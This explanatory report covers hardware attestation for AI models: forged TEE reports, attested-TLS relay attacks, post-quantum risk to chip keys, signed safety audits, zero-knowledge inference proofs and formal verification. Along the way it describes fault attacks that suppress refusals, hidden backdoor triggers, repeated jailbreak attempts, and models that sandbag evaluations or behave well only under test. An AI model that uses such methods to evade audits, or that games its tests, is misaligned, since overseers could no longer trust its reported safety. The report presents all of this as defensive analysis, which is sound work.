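The attack also works against NVIDIA's GPUs, and Chuang and colleagues did not have to extract a key from one. The CPU's TEE sets up the GPU's TEE and attests that both are in the same machine. With a forged CPU report, the researchers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They then ran GPU jobs without protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. A developer therefore gains little by also requiring a GPU report if the CPU's report may be false. One of the two applications the researchers broke was a front end for a language model.

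Some attacks need only software and no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one such flaw, Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. It let a malicious host read and change the memory of protected AMD virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. Manufacturers can usually fix such flaws with an update.

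A constraint can also fail while every key stays secret. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that hardware faults can suppress the trained refusals of small open models on edge devices that the attacker can physically access.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such attacks fall outside what its memory encryption protects against, as it had written in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. A developer who searches the catalogue for known flaws in a server will therefore not find TEE.fail.

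A repair would need new chips. Server CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way, so the encrypted data reveals when values repeat. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel dropped the stronger method to protect up to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update (a correction to a processor's built-in instructions) can change the encryption circuit. Intel's two latest server generations offer an integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel lists both generations as affected by TEE.fail.

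Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Whether this objection is fair depends on who controls the building that houses the hardware.

In a large cloud company's data centre, the vendors' answer is reasonable. An intruder would have to carry equipment past guards and biometric locks, attach it to a running server and come back for the data. An employee could do it more easily, but the company has little to gain from stealing its customers' data and a lot to lose if a colleague reports it. The TEE then only has to stop software attacks, which the vendors do claim it can.

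The essay on permissionless TEEs points out that a government could order a cloud company to help it, so no one would need to break in. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and bar the recipient from disclosing the demand. The author also suspects, without direct evidence, that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every CPU they sell, in which case a government could demand those too. For a developer worried about states, guarding the building that houses the hardware therefore protects least against the government of the country it is in.

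The vendors' answer is weak when the customer owns the machine. The bank's administrators work inside the guarded area. They can take a server down for maintenance, and nobody outside the bank would know what they did to it. The sample guarantee for the bank covered an administrator "who does not open the machines". That condition now excludes an attack that costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes. Without it, a developer relying only on an Intel or AMD TEE could not honestly give the guarantee. The same caution applies to products such as NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, which is meant to keep the infrastructure's owner outside the protected boundary. A developer should ask which CPU the servers contain and whether its maker considers physical attacks in scope.

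### Verified connections that end at another machine

An attacker may be able to use a real attestation report instead of forging one. Software that connects to a TEE over a network usually uses TLS, the protocol that also encrypts web pages. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the exchange so the client knows a genuine TEE is at the other end.

In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* publicized research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A client can verify the right server and still send its data to a compromised machine. If a key broker used such a connection, it could send that machine the key that decrypts the model's weights, even after a successful check.

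*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* found that an attacker could divert connections under Intel's own version of attested TLS and under a draft internet standard. A second problem remains even after designers fix this one. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection when the report is sent during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. They used a protocol analysis tool to prove that an attacker can relay a report from another machine under all seven.

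The attack works only if the attacker has the short-lived private key that the software in the TEE created for its connections. An attacker could get that key without physical access to the server if faulty software or poor random numbers made it predictable. Some AMD processors, for example, had a flaw that made them return insufficiently random values while signalling success. Releasing a key to an attested transport key relies on a similar assumption, that the transport key's private half never leaves the TEE.

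SC Media reports that the affected systems include Edgeless Systems' product Contrast and Meta's private processing for WhatsApp. In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed both as vulnerable in their own analysis. They add that security firms often review closed systems without formal analysis and so can miss such flaws.

The standards work moved quickly once the problem was public:

- **October 2025:** the researchers told the first vendor.
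- **March 2026:** the flaw received a CVE, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.
- **July 2026:** the Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its vulnerable code, and the draft standard's authors withdrew it.
- **September 2026:** Privasys, another affected developer, switched to attestation after the handshake.

Sardar and colleagues recommend that everyone make that switch. Once a connection exists, its two ends share a secret that nobody else has, and the TEE can include a value derived from it in the signed report. A report relayed from a different connection would then contain the wrong value. *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link*, a post on Google Cloud's security forum, says that the findings have pushed the Internet Engineering Task Force toward this approach. A newer draft keeps the early report and adds a second one later, so the matter isn't settled. *Session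 Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another fix, in which the TEE attests where the server's key for the current connection came from.

These repairs are all software changes, so a developer can require the bank to make them right away, which it couldn't do for a weakness in the chip.

### Keys and algorithms fixed in silicon

Because nobody can rewrite a root of trust, nobody can repair it either. How much of a system its owner can change after buying it varies from part to part:

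| Part | Replaceable after sale? |
|---|---|
| Transport key and its algorithm | Yes, with new software |
| The CPU's attestation key | Yes, it changes with security updates |
| Secret fused into the chip | No |
| Memory-encryption circuit | No |
| Start-up code in read-only memory, and the public key it trusts | No, unless the maker built in a spare |

The last row matters because of quantum computers. A sufficiently large one could work out the private key from the public key in older methods such as RSA and ECDSA. All the chips in a series share the maker's public key, so someone who derived the matching private key could sign firmware for all of them without opening a machine.

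Some proposed safety hardware would have an extreme form of this weakness. Ansari describes the security blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switches as using compact ECDSA circuits, with the public keys in unalterable memory. If ECDSA were broken, the same forged licence could unlock every block on a chip, even if there were 10,000 of them. Petrie suggests mixing in blocks that don't use public-key cryptography, which would help, but only if the designers did it before manufacture.

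Official advice to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, became more urgent in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a joint statement in which three US agencies said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster, and warned that buying equipment without post-quantum methods could "require costly hardware replacement". *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster move. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government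 encryption warnings spark confusion* had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also advised moving quickly.

The deadlines fall within the working life of chips now on sale. A presidential order of June 2026 requires US agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. A server that the bank buys in early 2027 and keeps for six years will still be running in 2033. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists the vulnerable standards and their replacements, so a developer can check a chip's start-up signature against the list before approving the chip.

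Replacing the key exchange is more urgent than replacing the signature, even though it is easier. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Someone who records the broker's message to the bank today and copies the encrypted weights could decrypt both once the older key exchange method is broken. A forged signature is useful only while some broker still accepts it.

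There are also doubts about the new methods. In late November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices but had no practical consequences for today's security systems. Matishak and Martin write that it was unclear whether the agencies' warning referred to this research. In its guidance, the NSA leaves the lattice-based standards unchanged. It tells operators to remove several older methods but does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them.

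Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness should be measured by the ability to swap algorithms. But if the algorithm in a chip's root of trust can be replaced, whoever controls the replacement can also take over the chip. A designer could limit this risk by building in two unrelated algorithms from the start and requiring a valid signature from each.

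### Who holds the machine

Since new memory encryption is years away, most remedies are meant to keep attackers away from the hardware. After TEE.fail, operators of several TEE networks began checking where machines were located or accepting only CPUs on an approved list. The essay on permissionless TEEs found no affected network whose operators planned to keep it open to anyone with a valid attestation report.

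Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, offers a general way to do this. Every server CPU with a TEE has its own identifier, which also appears in its attestation evidence. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate for that identifier:

certificate = Sign(organisation's key, chip identifier)

The Verifier runs the usual attestation check, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. This works even against forged reports. An attacker who breaks a second-hand server can sign any report with its key, but the maker's certificate ties that key to the server's identifier, and no trusted organisation has signed for that server. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies.

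These schemes protect the bank's weights from a thief with a server elsewhere, but not from the bank itself. A certificate would correctly show that the bank holds the machine, but the developer is worried about the bank's own staff. Sakurai excludes attackers inside the organisation and tampering in the supply chain. The certificate helps against the bank only if a third party runs the servers in its own building and signs for them.

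The organisation can also revoke a certificate, which is faster than reporting a broken chip to its maker and waiting for the maker to act. But somebody first has to notice the break, and a forged report gives no sign of one. Revocation can also come too late, because the encrypted weights sit on an ordinary disk and the forger needs only a 32-byte key from the broker to read them. Revoking the certificate an hour later doesn't take the key back. Revoking every vulnerable processor in advance would be safe but would cut off all the honest owners of Intel's recent server chips.

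Having several organisations run the same model makes tampering easier to detect. If the model gives repeatable answers, one honest operator out of three is enough to reveal that another has altered its copy. But each additional operator is also another place from which the weights can leak.

**Sealed enclosures.** A stronger approach is to put the memory inside a sealed case that erases its keys when someone opens it, as flexHEG and the secure weight module would. Ansari considers a single enclosure easier to harden than thousands of blocks spread over a chip, but it is also a single point of failure. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, so work begun now would finish in mid-2028 at the earliest. Other researchers are working on chips that store no key and instead regenerate it from tiny variations in the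 silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The essay on permissionless TEEs describes this as a four-year programme. These timelines are only estimates of effort, and nobody has yet shown that the resulting devices would withstand a state's laboratory.

**Inspection.** Until then, a developer could send people to inspect the bank's servers. Surprise visits alone would almost never catch an attack in progress. If inspectors came at 12 random moments in a year, the chance that one visit fell within a given 15-minute attack would be about 1 in 2,900. Seals on the server cases would leave evidence for the next visit, but the weights might be gone by then. The developer or a third party could watch the servers through cameras and raise the alarm in time, provided that someone can cut the server off from the broker before the attacker finishes. The bank would then have to accept outsiders watching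 its server room around the clock.

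## From the approved model to approved behaviour

Suppose the bank's server is genuine, its signing keys are secret, the weights in its memory have the approved hash, and every answer passes through the approved filter. Four of the five questions about the guarantee then have good answers. The fifth is whether the model behaves as required, which no hash can establish.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. For each proposal, the hardware signs a record of the model, the scoring rules, the text the model read and the score it gave. An applicant who appeals can have an auditor check that nobody swapped the model or changed the score afterwards. But Bicakci also cites research that found biases in language models' scores linked to a proposal's length,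 framing and institution. If the agency's model unfairly gives higher scores to proposals from famous universities, the hardware will still produce valid signatures for those scores. Bicakci therefore claims only that the system can show the right model processed the right input, and leaves the quality of the decision to other checks.

### What a valid report leaves open

Bias is one of several things that a valid attestation report leaves unproved. For the bank's licensed model, the others include:

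- whether its answers are correct
- whether it contains a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that switches off its refusals
- how it will respond to prompts that nobody has tried

A hidden trigger is part of the weights, so if the developer approves them without finding it, they will pass every later check. Testing is unlikely to find it. Suppose someone has trained the model to drop its refusals whenever a prompt contains a particular six-digit number, and a random test prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of containing that number. A test with 3,000 prompts would have about a 0.3% chance of finding the trigger.

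Untried prompts are a problem even if nobody has sabotaged the model. With the same weights, a model can refuse one prompt and answer a slightly different one. It can also refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, because the inference engine usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. If the model refuses a question 99% of the time, someone who asks it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

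Attestation still helps with these questions, because a customer who knows which model is running can look up the right test results.

### A signed safety test

A customer who looks up a test result has to trust whoever ran the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a TEE and having the hardware sign the result. The developer also wouldn't have to give its weights to an outside auditor, and the auditor wouldn't have to reveal the test questions, which the developer could train the model to pass.

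The procedure has six steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test, which consists of questions and a program that scores the answers.
2. If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer can first make a compressed version inside another TEE. The hardware signs the hashes of both versions.
3. A fresh TEE starts from published software and creates a pair of keys. The developer and the auditor each check its attestation report, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted test.
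4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model nor the scoring program can interfere with the rest of the software. Only the overall score comes out.
5. The hardware signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the weights and the test, and the TEE publishes it in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, a TEE compares the hash of the weights with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the weights and the score.

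Schnabl and colleagues assume that attackers can intercept and change network traffic, and that the machine's operator can copy its memory, restore an earlier state of the virtual machine, or look for leaks through timing and similar signals. They exclude denial of service, and everyone has to trust the maker of the TEE. They suggest repeating the test on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. Using more TEEs makes a score harder to forge, but it gives a thief more chances to steal the weights, because breaking any one of the TEEs is enough.

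They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The enclave had no GPU and little memory, so they used a version of the model that stores most weights in about four bits. They compared it with a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU server:

| | Enclave | GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
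| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference came from using a CPU, since the same work on a CPU without an enclave cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU computing. A test runs once for each version of a model, so even the prototype would be affordable for a short test of a small model.

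The scores are less informative than the signatures. The two toxicity rates are 12 and 13 answers out of 500, and 12 out of 500 is consistent with a true rate from about 1.4% to 4.1%. The experiment therefore can't show whether compression made the model more or less toxic. This matters because the second step lets a developer serve the full model based on a test of the compressed one. A regulator who cares about a safety constraint should insist on a test of the version customers will use.

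### What a clean test is worth

Suppose the bank's model does much better and gives no unsafe answers to 3,000 test prompts. If it fails on each prompt independently with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^3000. Statisticians find the highest plausible failure rate by setting this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

A model with a failure rate above 0.1% would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. But 0.1% of 10 million prompts a day is 10,000 failures. For large tests, the upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of prompts, which makes the effect of a longer test easy to work out:

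| Test prompts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures in 10 million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. The computing for a longer test need not be expensive. Generating 30 million answers of 256 tokens each with the small model in Schnabl and colleagues' experiment would cost about $9,200 at that experiment's GPU price. Finding 30 million realistic prompts and judging the answers correctly would be harder. If the automatic judge catches only 54% of unsafe answers, as the filter in Jin and colleagues' experiment did, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.18% after a test of 3,000 prompts in which the judge flags no unsafe answers.

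Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 5% chance of getting through the 3,000-prompt test without a failure. If its developer runs the test 20 times with fresh prompts and publishes only the best result, the chance that the published result shows no failures is 64%. The public log should therefore record the start of every test, so that a missing result is visible.

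The calculation also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent will search for a wording that works. If the model fails on 0.1% of prompts, even an attacker who tried prompts at random would have a 95% chance of success within 3,000 attempts, and real attackers learn from each refusal. Hiring people to attack the model gives better evidence about this threat than a random sample does, but if they fail, no formula converts that result into a limit on what the next attacker can do.

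Finally, the model might recognise the test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A model that can tell test prompts from real ones could also behave well just for the test, and the hardware would correctly sign the misleading score.

### Attesting how a model was made

A customer might also want evidence of how the model was trained. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation from software to "properties" of a model. It defines a property as a meaningful relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For example, the system could sign a statement that a given program fine-tuned the model with hash A on the dataset with hash B and produced the model with hash C. It covers preparing and describing datasets, training, fine-tuning, compression, evaluation and chat sessions. The verifier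 doesn't need to see the data or the weights, but gets the expected values from an authority they trust.

Datasets are awkward to measure. The Pile, a public collection of training text, takes up more than 800 gigabytes, which is too much for most protected memory. Training programs therefore read it from an ordinary disk, one record at a time and in random order, and the machine's operator could alter a record before the program reads it. A normal chain of hashes is no help because its final value depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a kind of hash that ignores order. A simple version would add up the hashes of the individual records:

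dataset measurement = H(record 1) + H(record 2) + … + H(record *n*), modulo a large number

The TEE hashes each record as it reads it, so an altered record changes the sum however the program shuffles the data.

On an Intel TDX server with an NVIDIA H100, the system slowed common operations by less than 11%, a much smaller slowdown than that of Schnabl and colleagues' CPU prototype. The system's threat model excludes physical attacks and side-channel leaks. The team also used an automatic analysis tool to check that the protocol meets its stated security goals if the hardware works as intended.

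With this system, a bank could show that it had fine-tuned the approved model with the approved program and that the result had passed the approved test. But the system can attest only to properties that someone has defined as measurements, such as which dataset a model was trained on. Before it could attest that a model is "unbiased", someone would have to choose a test and a passing score, and the limits of test samples would then apply again.

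### Proofs that need no trusted chip

All these statements depend on a signature from a chip. A zero-knowledge proof can show, without such a signature, which model produced an answer. *Zero-knowledge* means that the person checking the proof learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that customers might want a proof like this because they can't reliably tell from the text alone whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the text in transit.

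The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. When a prompt arrives, the server computes the answer and records the intermediate numbers. It then expresses the whole computation as a large set of equations and produces a proof that the numbers satisfy them. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

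This works only if the computation gives exactly the same result every time. Ordinary AI software rounds intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the final one. With three significant digits, for instance, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Current systems avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules.

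The time needed to produce a proof has fallen very quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 44 tokens a second. As recently as April 2026, Bicakci described such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models of this size.

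Sable and Anthropic's system, FlashProve, make different compromises:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | 32 billion weights |
| Proving time | 71 to 93 times an ordinary server's time to read the prompt | 41 to 50 times the time to compute the answer |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | About 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
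| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What one proof covers | By default, one token after a passage of up to 1,024 | The whole answer, including random choices and where it stops |

The range for FlashProve comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95 times. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable currently suits open-weight models and auditors.

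A Sable proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Proving 10 million such requests a day would cost $640,000 a day and occupy about 10,700 GPUs. A safety test needs far fewer proofs. Proving the answers to 3,000 test prompts of that length would cost $192. The judge's verdicts would also need proofs, and a closed model would need a proof system that hides its weights.

After the provider has committed to its answers, an auditor could also demand proofs for a random 0.1% of requests, which is 10,000 a day. If the provider had used a different model for 1% of requests, the sample would contain about 100 of them. This check would cost $640 a day and reveal routine substitution, but any single substituted answer would still have a 99.9% chance of going unchecked.

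A safety test of the original model doesn't automatically apply to the whole-number version that the proof is about, because the two sometimes choose different tokens. When Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-weight model and the original each chose their most likely next token, they disagreed at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. The provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version and test that one.

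Song's design avoids this by checking random samples of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. It is meant to catch providers who cut costs, for example by substituting a smaller model. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. That is tolerable when the concern is overcharging, but replacing a single "not" can reverse a safety instruction. Lowering this limit from a half to a tenth multiplies the computation needed for the proof by about 6.6. Even with the lower limit, the design does not cover small changes to the answer, false information from outside tools, or a model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short.

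Another approach checks only one path through the network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a computation takes 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system takes 388 seconds to prove one from Llama 2 7B. The proof contains the weights along the path, so this approach also suits models whose owners have less need to keep the weights secret.

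For the bank's licensed model, the biggest difference from a TEE is who can see the weights. A zero-knowledge proof hides them from the customer who checks it, but the machine that computes the answer has to have them in readable form:

| | TEE attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hides weights from the machine's operator | Yes, if the hardware holds | No |
| Survives a leaked hardware key | No | Yes |
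| Extra computing | Usually a few per cent on a GPU | 41 to 95 times the original |
| Establishes that the answer is safe | No | No |

A developer could combine them, using the TEE to keep the weights from the bank and occasional proofs to catch a forged attestation report.

### Could hardware demand a proof of behaviour?

Some researchers think the hardware should ask for more than the identity of a model. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) for "provably compliant hardware", which would run a program only after checking a mathematical proof that the program obeys the required rules. In outline, it would work like this:

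1. People write a rule in a formal language.
2. An AI system writes a program for the job, together with a proof that the program obeys the rule. If the ability exists only in a trained network, other tools first extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.
3. A small, well-tested program checks the proof.
4. The hardware runs the new program if the proof is valid and refuses if it isn't.

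Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, so nobody has to trust or even understand the AI system that found it. Even a system far more intelligent than its makers couldn't construct a valid proof of a false statement, which would make the method unusually attractive for controlling such systems.

A proof also covers every input, which no test can do. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. A suitable proof would rule out every violation that hidden triggers or adversarial prompts could cause.

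David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, with Tegmark and Omohundro among them, set out a more general version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guarantee in their sense needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets it. The proof may establish a probability instead of a certainty. Take an insulin pump controlled by AI. The world model would consist of equations for how insulin and food affect blood sugar, and the safety statement might be:

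P(blood sugar falls below 4 mmol/L on a given day) ≤ 0.000001

The verifier would have to show that this holds for every dose the controller could choose, given those equations. Engineers already reason this way about machines with few, measurable outputs. Gloria Z gives the example of a robot that can lift only 5 kilograms or move only 10 centimetres a second, and so is unlikely to injure anyone even if its training fails.

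### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs will not protect people from the threats that worry them most. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to a real pump and a real patient only as far as the equations describe them correctly.

The equations may be good enough for a pump, but Dickson doubts that they ever will be for the hardest cases. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use the method to ensure that DNA synthesis machines can't make anything dangerous. Proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does inside a human body and how it spreads between people. This would take an enormously detailed model and accurate data about the present state of whatever it describes. Dickson also expects that AI able to build such models would arrive too late, since it would already be powerful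 enough to cause the harm the proofs are meant to prevent. A guarantee about a physical machine also can't simply be distributed with its software, because somebody has to inspect the machine to confirm that it matches the description in the proof, and keep inspecting it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* already contains a partial reply. The model of the world doesn't have to be complete, and engineers can design it to overestimate danger. A DNA synthesiser could reject every sequence that resembles any part of a known pathogen. Engineers could prove that its software does this without modelling a human body, though the machine would also reject some harmless orders. For control systems like the pump, the machine can compare the model's predictions with its measurements and switch to a simple, safe routine when they diverge.

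This reply works by changing what is proved. A proof that the synthesiser refuses sequences similar to those on a list is useful, but it does not protect against a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list. Dickson's point about inspection also stands. Attestation and sealed enclosures can replace some inspection visits, but only if they withstand tampering by the machine's owner.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Formal guarantees are realistic where a system has few possible outputs and the safe range can be measured, as with doses, forces or permissions. A general chatbot produces text whose effects depend on who reads it, and nobody has written a world model that covers those effects.

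### What cheaper proofs change

Dickson wrote before AI systems could produce very large proofs. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, reports that Claude has since produced the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic notes that in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had begun a multi-year community effort to do the same.

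If proofs become this easy to produce, much of the software in a safety arrangement could have one. Engineers could try to prove that a key broker never releases a key without a valid and fresh report, or that no path leads from the model to the user except through the filter. They could also check a guarantee processor's circuit design this way before anyone manufactures it. Solberg notes that FlashProve's mathematical protocol already has a Lean proof, but its developers have only tested the programs that carry it out. A mistake in those programs could still let a false proof through.

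Proofs about circuits would not cover physical attacks. A proof that a chip keeps its key secret assumes that the chip behaves as designed, and an attacker who taps the memory or disturbs the power supply tries to break that assumption.

The cost of proofs was also never the only obstacle to proving good behaviour. Nobody needs to read the 13 million lines to know what Claude proved, because the theorem takes one sentence: for any whole number *n* above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*. The nerve-agent rule has no such sentence, and the obvious attempts to write one run into trouble:

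| Attempted rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| No answer contains any phrase on a list | A paraphrase or a translation gets through |
| No answer reaches the user unless the filter labels it safe | Engineers could prove this, but the filter still makes mistakes |
| No answer makes it easier for anyone to produce a nerve agent | This depends on what the reader already knows and can find elsewhere |

AI systems could help draft better definitions, but people would still have to decide whether a definition matches what they mean. An error in the definition would be worse than an error in a proof, because the checker would reject a faulty proof but accept a correct proof of the wrong rule.

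The bank could avoid the problem by giving the model a narrower job. If the model only had to choose one of 200 approved letters and fill in a name and an amount, engineers could prove that nothing else leaves the server, whatever the weights contain. No prompt or hidden trigger could then produce a recipe for a nerve agent, though the model might still send a customer the wrong letter. But the bank would have to give up open questions and free-form answers, which are probably why it wanted a large language model.
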